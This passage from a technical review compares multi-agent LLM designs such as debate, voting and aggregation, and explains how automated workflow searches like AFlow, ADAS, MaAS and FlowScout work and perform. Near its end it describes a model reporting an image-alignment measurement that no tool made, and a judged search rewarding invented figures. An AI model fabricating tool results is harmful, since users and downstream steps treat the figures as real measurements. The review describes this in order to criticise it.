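Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, several of them about debate. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included repeated sampling, but in 53 of these it did not beat repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion may not hold for the whole field.

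### Dividing a fixed thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether a fixed amount of reasoning works better in a single agent or divided among several. They capped thinking tokens, which are the intermediate reasoning a model writes, excluding the prompt and final answer. The single agent could use all the tokens up to the limit. In the debate, two agents split the same total, answered, and criticized each other, and another model call produced the final answer. In a third design, several agents answered independently and a judge model chose the best answer. The averages cover four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

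| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Independent answers with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate was clearly ahead only at a budget of 100 tokens, where the models produced almost no useful reasoning. It was still the most consistent of the five multi-agent designs tested, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions it beat the standard single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. Part of that lead may come from unequal token use. A single Gemini agent tended to stop reasoning well before it reached its token cap, while several calls together produced more visible reasoning. Prompting the single agent to think for longer narrowed the gap.

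None of the designs counted votes, so these results don't show how debate compares with majority voting. The budget also favors debate, because it leaves out the text that agents read from one another. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), which studies agents that call tools, uses a stricter count that covers everything each system's agents write, including tool-call arguments and messages to other agents.

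### How discussion goes wrong

Agents often give up correct answers during debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after debate. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell in all ten groups. Across three benchmarks, it fell in 21 of 30 cases, though many of the changes were within the margin of error. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on general-knowledge questions in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents.

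When agents changed their answers, they switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would be scored only on correctness, but this didn't reduce the harmful switches.

The damage also depends on how many agents were right to begin with. Suppose that in each round 20% of wrong agents correct themselves and 10% of right agents switch to a wrong answer. If 60% start out right, 8% of all agents correct themselves and 6% switch to a wrong answer, so accuracy rises to 62% after one round. If 80% start out right, 4% correct themselves and 8% switch to a wrong answer, so accuracy falls to 76%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sets out this simple model, in which a debate that helps a weak group can harm a strong one.

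Errors are harder to notice when agents agree early. In the MMLU-Pro test, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A developer who treats a unanimous result as a sign of confidence would therefore be misled much more often after a debate. Du and colleagues had already noticed that agents would confidently affirm a wrong consensus. If the agents share an error from the start, discussion is even less likely to correct it, because none of them offers an alternative.

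### Mixed models and better rules

Debate's defenders reply that these failures come from poor design. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents told to win an argument produce misleading claims, while agents told to agree drop useful objections. In the paper's alternative, two different models debate only if their first answers disagree. They supply missing evidence, support their claims with quotations that a program checks, and accept good points from each other. A judge then decides.

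The main test was finding errors in other models' responses, scored with F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. Over ten repetitions, GPT-4o-mini debating with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 83.5, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. Voting over samples from both models levelled off below the debate's score, even with 28 calls. This is the best evidence here that debate can beat voting with similar compute, but the gain depends on which models are paired. When GPT-4o-mini debated the weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored 79.4, less than GPT-4o-mini alone. On grade-school maths, debate between two smaller models also didn't beat the better model alone.

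Mixing models makes sense because different models make different errors. Chen and colleagues calculate that a judge that always picked the right answer when either of two models had it would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. Real groups gain much less. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, debate among one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral agent raised accuracy on general knowledge from 58% to 63%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%.

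Choi and colleagues tried another remedy, having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. With Qwen and two rounds of revision, this raised debate's average from 73.3% to 76.3%, just below the plain vote's 76.9%. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer, the average reached 82.9% after five rounds. No deployed system has the answer key, but the result shows how much debate could gain from a reliable way to recognize correct answers.

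A program can also have its agents vote first and discuss further only when they disagree. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) applies this to predicting diagnoses from clinical notes. Three specialist agents vote, and only contested cases go to an arbitration step that uses more tokens. The system reached an F1 of 87.5 with 15,500 tokens per note, compared with 85.8 and 6,300 tokens for a majority vote. Such a rule saves tokens on easy cases, but when the agents agree on a wrong answer, it accepts that answer without further discussion.

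Tools offer a better way to settle some disagreements. If two agents disagree about whether an image is cloudy, the program can measure the cloud cover instead of having them persuade each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication can help: outside checks of this kind, models with less correlated errors, and agents that hold different information. Different information doesn't guarantee success, however. In a test that divided the evidence among five Llama agents, debate scored 18.2%, while one call with all the evidence scored 92.5%.

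### Combining tool plans

Voting requires a program to recognize when two answers are the same, which is hard for tool plans. The ten tool calls for the burned-area question have 280 valid orders, so three agents could easily write three correct plans that don't match.

One solution is to run every plan and vote on the final answers. *Aviary* (2024) used this method to raise the accuracy of tool-using agents by about 20 points on multiple-choice science questions, after removing failed and unsure runs. But five runs of the burned-area workflow would take fifty tool calls, and a tool that sends email shouldn't run five times. The program would also need a rule for treating 398 and 402 hectares as the same answer.

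Some published "majority voting" scores on tool tasks measure how reliably an agent succeeds rather than how well voting selects a result. For some tasks, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) counts a task as solved if most runs pass the benchmark's own check. A deployed system has to choose which result to return without such a check.

A program can also ignore the order and compare only the tools. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) leaves out order when it analyses successful runs, because including it added noise. The program could then keep each tool that appears in most of the plans. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) uses a similar item-by-item vote to rank search results from three agents, and the vote put a correct result first more often than joining the lists did. However, tools depend on one another, unlike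 search results, which can be used separately.

Suppose three agents all plan to fetch the images, compute the burn indices and map the change. One also plans to align the images, and another to correct for haze. A tool-by-tool vote drops both extra steps, since each has only one vote out of three. In a debate, the agent that planned the alignment can read about the haze correction and add it to its own plan. It can just as easily copy a useless step, such as ship detection. The chance to combine plans may be why debate found 62% of the key tools on GeoPlan-bench, compared with 40% for a single chain of thought. Li and colleagues didn't test any other way of merging three drafts, so the gain could come from having three drafts rather than from discussing them.

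A simpler alternative is to have one model read all the drafts and write the final plan. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests a version in which an agent reads complete records of earlier runs, including their tool calls. With GLM-4.7-Flash, one run averaged 30.0%, a majority vote over eight runs 32.8%, and the agent aggregating eight runs 47.9%. The agent sometimes found the right answer when only a minority of runs had it, or when none did. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this kind of single merging call as the baseline for debates with free-form answers, with total token use held equal. Drafting three tool plans and merging them takes four model calls, while a two-round debate among three agents takes six and may still end with three different plans.

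## Searching for a workflow automatically: how AFlow works

A developer who can't tell whether a task needs a vote, a review step or just a better prompt can try each one on example questions and keep whichever works best. AFlow automates this trial and error. The optimizer model edits a workflow, and the executor model runs the result on the validation set. Zhang and colleagues allowed twenty rounds per task, and each search started from a single model call with no instructions.

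### What the search maximizes

Let T be a task, such as a collection of grade-school maths problems, and let G(W, T) be the score that workflow W gets on it. The goal is to find

W* = arg max G(W, T), over all W in S,

which is the highest-scoring workflow in S, the set of workflows that the program may build.

In the general version of this problem, a search could vary the model, temperature, output format and prompt of every node, as well as the edges between nodes. AFlow fixes the first three. That leaves

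S = {(P₁, …, Pₙ, E, O₁, …, Oₙ)},

where each P is a prompt, E is the code that connects the steps, and each O is an operator. This makes the search easier, but it also means that AFlow can't discover that one step needs a larger model, or that a vote needs a higher temperature to produce varied answers.

G has to be a number that a program can compute repeatedly without human help. For maths, the program compares the final answer with the answer key, and for coding it runs tests. Where there is no answer key, another model can act as a judge, but its scores may not separate good workflows from bad ones very well. Zhang and colleagues tried this on research proposals, with GPT-4o as the judge and three paid people as a check. Over eight rounds, the people's average scores ranged from 9.7 to 19.1 out of 20, while the judge's ranged only from 17.6 to 19.7. The judge and the people agreed on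 the best and worst rounds, so the search still found the workflow that people rated highest. But when scores differ by only a few tenths of a point, a search could easily choose a worse workflow.

### The seven operators

| Operator | What it does | Runs code? |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes an answer or a program | No |
| Format | Puts an answer into the required form | No |
| Review and Revise | Criticizes an answer, then rewrites it | No |
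| Ensemble | Picks one of several candidate answers | No |
| Test | Runs a candidate program on test cases and repairs it | Yes |
| Programmer | Writes a Python program that solves the problem, and runs it | Yes |
| Custom | Makes one model call with a prompt that the optimizer writes | No |

Ensemble labels the candidate answers A, B, C and so on, shows them all to a model, and returns the one whose letter the model gives. This resembles majority voting, but no program counts the answers, so the model may or may not choose the most common one.

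Test and Programmer are the two operators that run code outside the language model. Test runs a candidate program on example cases. If a case fails, a model uses the error to rewrite the program, up to three times. Programmer has a model write a function and then runs it, with a limit of 180 seconds and at most three attempts. It suits maths problems because Python makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than a language model.

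Custom is the most flexible operator, because the optimizer can use it to build a planner, a translator or a second reviewer by writing a different prompt.

People still choose which operators go into the search. EvoAgentX's *AFlow Optimizer Tutorial*, the guide to a separate open-source version of AFlow, lists a different set for each kind of task. The set for coding tasks includes Test, the set for maths tasks includes Programmer, which runs Python, and the set for HotpotQA includes neither. Including Programmer is one of the most important design decisions for maths tasks, and a person makes it before the search starts.

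### One round, step by step

Before the search starts, AFlow runs the blank template five times on the validation set, which is a fifth of the data, and keeps the problems whose scores vary most between runs. This saves money, since a problem that every workflow solves can't help rank them. But it also removes problems that the template always gets wrong, some of which a new ability, such as running code, might solve.

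The filter may also remove very little. In the search log for MATH, a set of competition problems, every printed score equals a whole number of correct answers divided by 595. That fits 119 problems run five times each, which is only slightly fewer than a fifth of the 617 MATH problems (about 123).

The main loop then looks roughly like this:

```
for round in range(2, 21):
    parent = pick(three_best + [blank])
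    edit, child = optimizer(parent, history[parent], error_log[parent])
    score[child] = mean(run(child, validation) for i in range(5))
    history[parent] += [(edit, score[child], score[child] > score[parent])]
    if no_progress_for_five_rounds():
        break
return the workflow with the highest score
```

The program first picks a parent from the three best workflows so far and the blank template. Including the blank template lets the search start over if those three workflows all share the same mistake.

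The optimizer then receives the parent's code and prompts, a list of earlier edits to that parent with their results, and a log of questions the parent got wrong, with the expected answers. It is instructed to make a single modification. It may add, change or delete nodes and prompts, and it may use loops and conditions, but the graph's complexity must not exceed 10. Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret. If a child both adds a review step and rewrites the main prompt, a drop in its score won't show which change caused it.

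The executor runs the child workflow five times on the validation problems, and the program averages the scores. EvoAgentX uses three runs in its example, which takes less compute but gives a noisier score.

Finally, the program records the edit under its parent and marks it as a success or a failure. When the program picks that parent again, the optimizer can read which edits worked and which didn't. The search ends after twenty rounds, or earlier if the leading workflows haven't improved for five rounds in a row. In the released program, early stopping is an option the user can switch on.

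### How this differs from ordinary Monte Carlo tree search

Zhang and colleagues describe AFlow as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known for its use in programs that play Go. In a Go program, each node of the tree is a board position and each branch is a move. The program follows a series of moves from the current position, estimates who will win from the position it reaches, and uses that estimate to update the score of every position along the way. It can't score a position in the middle of the game until it has explored what could follow.

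In AFlow, each tree node is a complete workflow that the program can run and score immediately, and each branch is an edit to a workflow. (These tree nodes are different from the nodes inside a workflow.) The program chooses what to expand from a short list of top-scoring workflows anywhere in the tree, rather than by walking down from the root. It passes the result of an edit back only to the immediate parent, so a poor result doesn't count against workflows further up the tree.

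The tree therefore serves mainly to keep each workflow's history separate, so the optimizer's prompt includes a few relevant edits instead of everything the search has tried. ADAS, an earlier search program, put all its past workflows into the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its weak results to the irrelevant material that accumulated there.

The AFlow paper also argues that the search can reach any workflow in principle, because code can express any procedure and every valid edit has some chance of appearing. Generating characters at random would also reach any workflow eventually, so this guarantee is very weak evidence of what AFlow can find in twenty rounds.

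### Choosing which workflow to edit

Always editing the best workflow would be risky, because its lead might be luck and its design might be a dead end. AFlow therefore mixes an equal chance for every candidate with a chance that depends on the score:

P(i) = λ × 1/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)).

Here n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of candidate i, and s_max is the best score. λ sets how much of the probability the program splits equally among the candidates, and α sets how strongly the program favours high scores. The paper's main text gives λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4.

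Suppose three candidates score 80, 75 and 60 percent. Their differences from the best score are 0, −5 and −20. Multiplying these by 0.4 and taking exponentials gives exp(0) = 1, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−8) = 0.0003. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives 0.881, 0.119 and 0.0003. The program then multiplies these by 0.8 and adds 0.2/3 = 0.067 to each. The last column shows the results if the program stores the same scores as fractions.

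| Score | Probability if scores are 80, 75, 60 | Probability if scores are 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.07 | 0.32 |

With the same formula and constants, the program edits the best workflow about three times out of four when scores are percentages, but chooses almost at random among the leading workflows when they are fractions. With fractions, the largest difference in scores is only 0.2, and exp(−0.08) is still 0.92.

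The paper doesn't state which scale the formula uses. The MATH log stores scores as fractions, so the code would have to multiply them by 100 to get the focused version. The log is weak evidence that it does. From round 5 to round 19, the program had at least four workflows to choose from, and it returned to the blank template once. We would expect about four returns if the odds were nearly equal, and about one if they were based on percentages. Fifteen draws are too few to be sure, so anyone who runs or reimplements AFlow should check the scale in the selection function.

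The constants also need checking, because the detailed algorithm in the paper's appendix swaps them, with λ = 0.4 and α = 0.2. On the percentage scale, this changes the three probabilities to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 and makes the search noticeably more exploratory.

### Two searches in detail

#### Grade-school maths

The search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, started with one model call and no prompt. The optimizer added one operator in each of rounds 2 and 3. In rounds 8 and 10, it changed only the wording of a prompt. These edits led to the best workflow.

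In round 5, the optimizer added a review step that could change the answer directly, without any further reasoning, and accuracy fell. The review step could overwrite a result that the earlier steps had worked out at length. Adding a reviewer to the burned-area workflow could do the same harm if it changed the number of hectares without access to the images.

In round 14 the optimizer added a step that rephrased each problem before solving it. The new prompt put too much emphasis on discounts, and accuracy fell again. The optimizer works from a log of wrong answers, which probably included some shopping problems that it tried to fix with a general instruction. An engineer who patches a prompt after looking at three failures makes the same mistake. Here, testing the edit on the whole validation set revealed the mistake, and the search returned to an earlier workflow.

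#### Competition maths

The MATH log is more revealing, because it gives a score for each edit.

| Round | Parent | Edit | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Blank template | 48.7% |
| 2 | 1 | Add Programmer, then tidy the answer | 52.4% |
| 3 | 2 | Add Ensemble | 52.8% |
| 5 | 3 | Add a detailed written solution as another candidate | 55.1% |
| 8 | 1 | Add Ensemble to the blank template | 43.4% |

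The search found its best workflow in round 5, and the next fourteen rounds didn't improve on it. Of the eighteen edits in rounds 2 to 19, five produced a workflow that scored higher than the one it was edited from.

When a search edits free-form code, it can lose whole rounds to bugs. Three edits scored exactly zero, most likely because the edited code crashed or returned its answer in the wrong form. The blank template solves nearly half of these problems, so a bad idea alone is unlikely to bring the score to zero. In round 12, for example, the optimizer tried generating several solution approaches and having Ensemble choose among them, and scored zero. In round 16, it tried an edit with the same description, from the same parent, and scored 52.1%.

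The description of an edit is a poor predictor of its effect, even when the code works. The optimizer added Ensemble to the round 2 workflow three separate times, with nearly the same explanation, and the resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. Differences in the prompts and code, along with chance, changed the score more than most of the deliberate improvements did.

Explaining a result afterwards is also hard. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in round 8 to the removal of Programmer, but round 8 edited the blank template, which never had Programmer. Elsewhere they give a more plausible reason, that the new prompt, unlike the one in round 2, didn't ask for the final answer in the box notation that MATH uses.

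The search also became narrow from round 9 onwards, when nearly every edit was another way to write more solutions or more detailed ones and then pick or polish the best. The optimizer's instructions encourage this by listing reviewing, revising and "ensemble", described there as generating several answers and checking the majority, as suggested methods.

### The workflows that won

On MATH, the winning workflow produces four candidate solutions:

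1. Programmer writes and runs a Python program, and a model call turns the output into a full solution.
2. Another call writes a detailed solution without code.
3. Two more calls each write an ordinary step-by-step solution.
4. Ensemble picks one of the four.

This is close to a vote among four samples, but one has the advantage of being calculated by a program. The other three come from different prompts, so the errors of all four should be less alike than those of four samples from one prompt.

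The search found its best workflow for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in round 14. Roughly as a programmer would, the workflow writes three programs, picks one and runs Test on it. If the program still fails after Test's own repairs, one more call tries to fix it.

On HotpotQA, the workflow writes three answers, picks one and then cuts it down to a bare name or phrase. The last step matters because the benchmark computes F1 on the words of an answer, using the same formula as for tool choice. If the reference is "nurse" and the system answers "Her profession was nurse", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/4, so F1 is 0.40. Removing the extra words raises F1 to 1.0, even though the longer answer was already correct.

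Part of what AFlow learns is therefore the answer format the benchmark requires. This is useful to a developer whose real system needs a strict format. But a person could add the same instruction to a chain-of-thought prompt in a minute, and the published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from formatting and how much from better reasoning.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks in 2024, with GPT-4o mini as the executor. They ran every method three times on the test set and averaged the scores. Majority voting used five answers. Maths scores are the share of problems solved, coding scores are the share of programs that pass their tests, and scores on the two reading benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, are word-level F1.

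| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Majority voting | ADAS | AFlow | AFlow's lead over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 67.9 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 | 4.6 |
| DROP (calculating from a passage) | 78.5 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 88.6 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 3.1 |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 92.4 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 | 0.8 |
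| MATH (competition maths) | 48.8 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 | 5.8 |
| Average | 74.7 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 | 4.3 |

The 5.7% improvement given in the paper's abstract is relative. AFlow averaged 80.3 and majority voting, the best hand-designed method, averaged 76.0, a difference of 4.3 points. The reported 19.5% improvement over ADAS is also relative and amounts to 13.1 points. ADAS is a weak baseline here, since its workflows did worse than a single direct call to GPT-4o mini, which averaged 72.8.

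The two largest gains, on MBPP and MATH, came from workflows that ran code. None of the hand-designed methods in the comparison ran code. They were a direct call, chain-of-thought, majority voting, a debate among personas, repeated self-criticism, and MedPrompt, a voting method from medicine. A developer writing a workflow for Python exercises would very likely have it run each program before submitting it. The 9.8-point gain on MBPP therefore reflects both the search and the Test operator, and it would be fairer to compare AFlow with a hand-written workflow that has the same operator.

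MBPP doesn't come with separate public tests, so the Test operator used the first test case of each problem. If the final score also counts that case, the AFlow workflow could check its program against one of the scored tests, while the other methods couldn't.

Majority voting may also have been at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues set GPT-4o mini's temperature to 0. At that setting, a model given the same prompt five times tends to give nearly the same answer each time. If the setting applied to the baseline, as the description of the experiment suggests, it could explain why voting gained only 1.3 points over a single chain of thought. AFlow's workflow for MATH is less affected because several of its candidate answers come from different prompts.

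Some of the smaller leads amount to very few problems. The test set used 131 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so a 3.1-point lead there is four problems. On GSM8K, a direct call already scored 92.7%, so any workflow had little room to improve on it.

### Searching without the ready-made operators

To see how much the operators contribute, Zhang and colleagues ran the GSM8K search again with only Custom available. The best workflow scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% with the full set of operators and 92.8% for the best hand-designed method. The search also reached good workflows in fewer rounds when it had the full set.

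Without the predefined operators, the optimizer built its own version of Ensemble. One call solves the problem with algebra, another with a diagram or some other method, and a third by making an estimate and refining it. A fourth call compares the three solutions and chooses one. Asking for different methods is a sensible way to get varied answers from a model at temperature 0.

The optimizer's usual instructions recommend generating multiple answers with different prompts and then choosing among them. If it had those instructions here, the paper seems to give it too much credit by presenting this as an independent discovery, though the optimizer still had to turn the suggestion into working code and prompts.

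The test also provides little evidence about tasks where the operators matter most. GPT-4o mini solves most GSM8K problems without help, so removing the Python tool lowers the score only slightly. MATH and MBPP would have been better choices because their winning workflows depend on running code.

### Moving a workflow to another model

A searched workflow is more valuable if it keeps working when the developer changes models. For HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues searched once with GPT-4o mini as the executor and once with DeepSeek-V2.5 and then ran both workflows on four models.

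| Model running the workflow | Best hand-designed method | Workflow found with GPT-4o mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.6% | 94.7% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 90.0% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.9% | 95.4% | 94.7% |

Seven of the eight combinations of workflow and model beat the best hand-designed method for the same model. The exception is the DeepSeek workflow on GPT-4o mini, which did slightly worse than majority voting. Each of the two smaller models did best with the workflow the search had tuned for it. A workflow therefore works reasonably well on other models, but a developer who switches models should at least compare it with a simple baseline again.

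On the stronger models, the leads are only one or two problems out of 131. The savings from using a weaker model are clearer. GPT-4o mini with its own workflow solved 94.7% of the test problems for about 5 cents in total. Calling GPT-4o directly solved 93.9% for 64 cents, and majority voting with GPT-4o mini solved 91.6% for 18 cents. These figures use 2024 prices and exclude the cost of finding the workflow.

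### Tasks that need outside tools

None of the six benchmarks requires a system to choose between outside services, such as an optical and a radar archive, to pass a date to a download function, or to recover when a server returns nothing. Running Python is the only tool use in the experiments. The workflow fixes when that happens, so the executor writes the program but doesn't choose the tool.

This makes the results hard to apply to the burned-area question. A search with these seven operators could improve how a model reads the question, checks its arithmetic or words the report, but the resulting workflow couldn't fetch an image, because no operator does that. The search might find a prompt that lists the right tools in the right order, but G would then have to score the list instead of the measured area. To search over real tool calls, a developer would have to add each service as an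 operator and pay for the calls on every validation run. With 119 examples and five runs of each, one round of the search would run the ten-call burned-area workflow 595 times, making 5,950 tool calls.

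## Choosing another search method and letting it use real tools

AFlow builds workflows from operators that people chose, scores them on labelled examples, and uses the best-scoring one for every question. Other search methods change one or more of these decisions, which also changes what a developer has to supply. Most of them can't add, remove or reorder individual calls to an outside service, but FlowScout, a system from 2026, can.

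### One workflow for every question

ADAS, the earlier search program that AFlow outperformed in the original comparison, gives the optimizer more freedom than AFlow does. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) introduced it in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, which shares its title with the survey by Madžar and Mekterović. The optimizer receives fewer than 100 lines of supporting code for basic functions such as calling a model, and writes the rest of the agent as a Python function.

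1. The program fills an archive with known designs, such as chain-of-thought and debate, and their scores.
2. The optimizer reads the archive, describes a new design and writes the code. It then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. The program runs the code on the validation examples. If the code fails, the optimizer has up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The program adds the design and its score to the archive, and the loop repeats 25 or 30 times.

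The archive keeps designs that scored badly because a later design may reuse part of them. In a search on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent used a feedback step that combined ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12, though none of the designs that introduced those ideas had scored well. AFlow's optimizer would be less likely to combine ideas from different parts of a search, because it reads only the edits made to one parent. A developer could show the optimizer only part of the archive to keep irrelevant designs out of the prompt. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) treats this selection as a separate step of the loop.

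ADAS needs scored examples but no training. The ARC search used only 20 validation puzzles, with five runs on each.

*A²Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps AFlow's search but has a model derive the operators from expert solutions. The model turns each solved example into a short program and treats each block as an operator. It groups blocks that do similar jobs, generalizes the groups along six separate lines of reasoning, with three drafts in each, and merges the results. The final operators are broad, such as "execute" and "verify".

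A²Flow also lets each operator read the output of every earlier operator instead of just the previous one. This keeps details from getting lost, but it gives the operators more text to read. In a chain of ten operators that each write 300 tokens, the operators would read a total of 13,500 tokens of earlier output, compared with 2,700 in a simple chain.

The method needs expert solutions as well as a way to score answers. It uses the same fifth of the data to derive the operators and to score the workflows, so the operators may fit those examples unusually well. Broad operators can also leave out the knowledge that made the expert solutions useful. If aligning an image and computing a burn index both become "execute", the operator set doesn't show that alignment has to come first.

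### A different workflow for each question

Running a debate among several agents wastes money when one call would answer the question. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, therefore train a small network, called the controller, to choose operators for each question. Their system, MaAS, builds a workflow of up to four layers. At each layer, the controller scores every operator based on the question and the operators already chosen. It then activates operators, starting with the highest-scoring, until their combined score passes 0.3. One option is to stop, so an easy question may use only one or two layers.

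During training, MaAS samples four workflows for each labelled question and gives workflow k the weight

m_k = p_k ÷ Σp − λ × C_k ÷ ΣC.

In the simplest case, p_k is 1 if the workflow answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. C_k is the number of tokens it used, and λ, which sets how much token use matters, was between 0.001 and 0.01. Training makes workflows with higher weights more likely.

Suppose the four workflows cost 1, 2, 3 and 4 cents, and λ is 0.01. If only the first and last are right, their weights are 0.499 and 0.496 and the other two are just below zero, so the differences come almost entirely from accuracy. If all four are right, the weights range from 0.249 to 0.246 and differ only because of cost. A strong model that answers most training questions correctly therefore pushes the controller towards cheap workflows, as Jwalapuram and colleagues observed with GPT-5 on one benchmark.

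MaAS needs labelled examples and training, but once trained, it chooses a workflow without an extra call to a large model. The training can be fairly cheap. One pass over the 119 MATH examples, with four samples each, takes 476 workflow runs, while twenty rounds of AFlow take 11,900. Zhang, Niu and colleagues put the cost at $3.38 for MaAS and $22.50 for AFlow.

*MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs no labelled examples, because it designs a workflow after the question arrives. It first runs four standard methods on the question: chain-of-thought, majority voting, debate and repeated self-criticism. A model then divides the question into subtasks, assigns one or more of these methods to each, and writes the result as code. After the code runs, the model reviews the intermediate outputs to check whether each subtask was solvable and whether the subtasks together cover the whole question.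 It uses its findings in the next design. The model picks the final answer from nine candidates, five from the designs and four from the standard methods.

The system needs that final choice because later designs aren't always better. On two reasoning benchmarks with GPT-4o, accuracy averaged 42.0% with the choice and 20.3% when the system returned the last design's answer instead.

MAS-Zero avoids labelling but uses more computation on every question. If each of the nine candidates ran the ten-call burned-area workflow once, a single question would take ninety tool calls. The model also has to choose among them without an answer key. Ke, Xu and colleagues suspect that a search agent's mistakes are harder to detect because they rest on retrieved text. A burned area calculated from misaligned images would be similarly hard to reject, because the images and the calculation are both real.

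A developer can also train the model that designs the system. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator that writes a complete multi-agent system in one response. The orchestrator uses two functions, one to create an agent and one to connect agents. It has access to each agent's name and settings but not to its internal workings. A program runs the system and scores it 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. As in AgentFlow, training compares each score with the scores of other attempts at the same question.

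On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, the trained orchestrator usually started three or four multi-turn search agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. Models already trained to reason made worse orchestrators. They tended to solve the problem themselves and then hand it to a single agent, even when that agent was the stronger model.

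The orchestrator finalizes its design before any agent runs, so it can't add a radar step after an optical image turns out to be cloudy. *E³-Orch* (2026) plans in milestones and bases each new one on the results so far.

| Method | When it fixes the workflow | What it needs beforehand | Extra model calls to design each workflow at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow and ADAS | Before use | Scored examples | None |
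| A²Flow | Before use | Scored examples and expert solutions | None |
| MaAS | For each question | Labelled examples and training | None |
| MAS-Orchestra | For each question | Labelled examples and reinforcement learning | One |
| MAS-Zero | For each question | No labelled examples | Many |

### Tool results that no tool produced

Suppose a developer runs a search on the burned-area task with operators that only call a model. The error log shows that the images were misaligned, so the optimizer adds a step with the prompt "Align both images and report the remaining offset." The executor model replies that both images are aligned to within 0.3 pixels. The next step uses this figure as a measurement, although no program has aligned the images or measured the offset.

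Chain-of-thought can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to notice in a workflow, because the diagram shows a box called "align images" whether or not that step runs the real tool.

Scoring may not solve the problem either. If the program checks the number of hectares against a reference, nearly every candidate fails because changing the prompt can't give the workflow access to the images, so the search ranks candidates mostly by luck. If a model judges the written report, the search may favour whichever workflow invents the most convincing figures.

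In *FLOWSCOUT*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize AFlow and A²Flow, saying that their nodes consist entirely of model operations. This is slightly too strong for AFlow, because its Programmer and Test operators run code. Whether the criticism applies to AFlow depends on which operators a developer includes. When Jwalapuram and colleagues tested AFlow on BrowseComp-Plus, all three of its operators were model calls.

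Some of the other methods do allow tools. An agent written by ADAS could call any function its code can reach, though Hu, Lu and Clune tested ADAS only on single-step questions and left tools such as search engines to future work. MaAS has a ReAct operator that can search the web and run code, and MAS-Orchestra has its search agent, but in both systems a ready-made agent makes the calls. If a ReAct agent doesn't align the images, the search can rewrite its prompt or choose another operator, but it can't insert the missing call because tool calls aren't nodes in the search.

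### How FlowScout builds a workflow around tool calls

FlowScout represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes are either model calls or tool calls. An edge either passes data between two nodes or controls whether and when a node runs. The search starts from records of past tasks, each containing a question, a reference answer and a validated log of the tool calls that solved the task. FlowScout divides these records into an optimization set, used to guide the edits, and a validation set, used to select the final workflow.

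#### A first workflow from past logs

FlowScout builds its starting workflow by applying process mining, a technique for finding common procedures in event logs, to the order of tool calls in the optimization set. Starting from a blank workflow would waste many rounds on graphs that don't run. The mined skeleton can contain sequences, alternatives, parallel branches and repeated calls. For example, if image alignment comes before haze correction in some burned-area logs and after it in others, the miner can put the two steps on parallel branches. FlowScout then adds a model call at the start to interpret the question and another at the end to write the answer.

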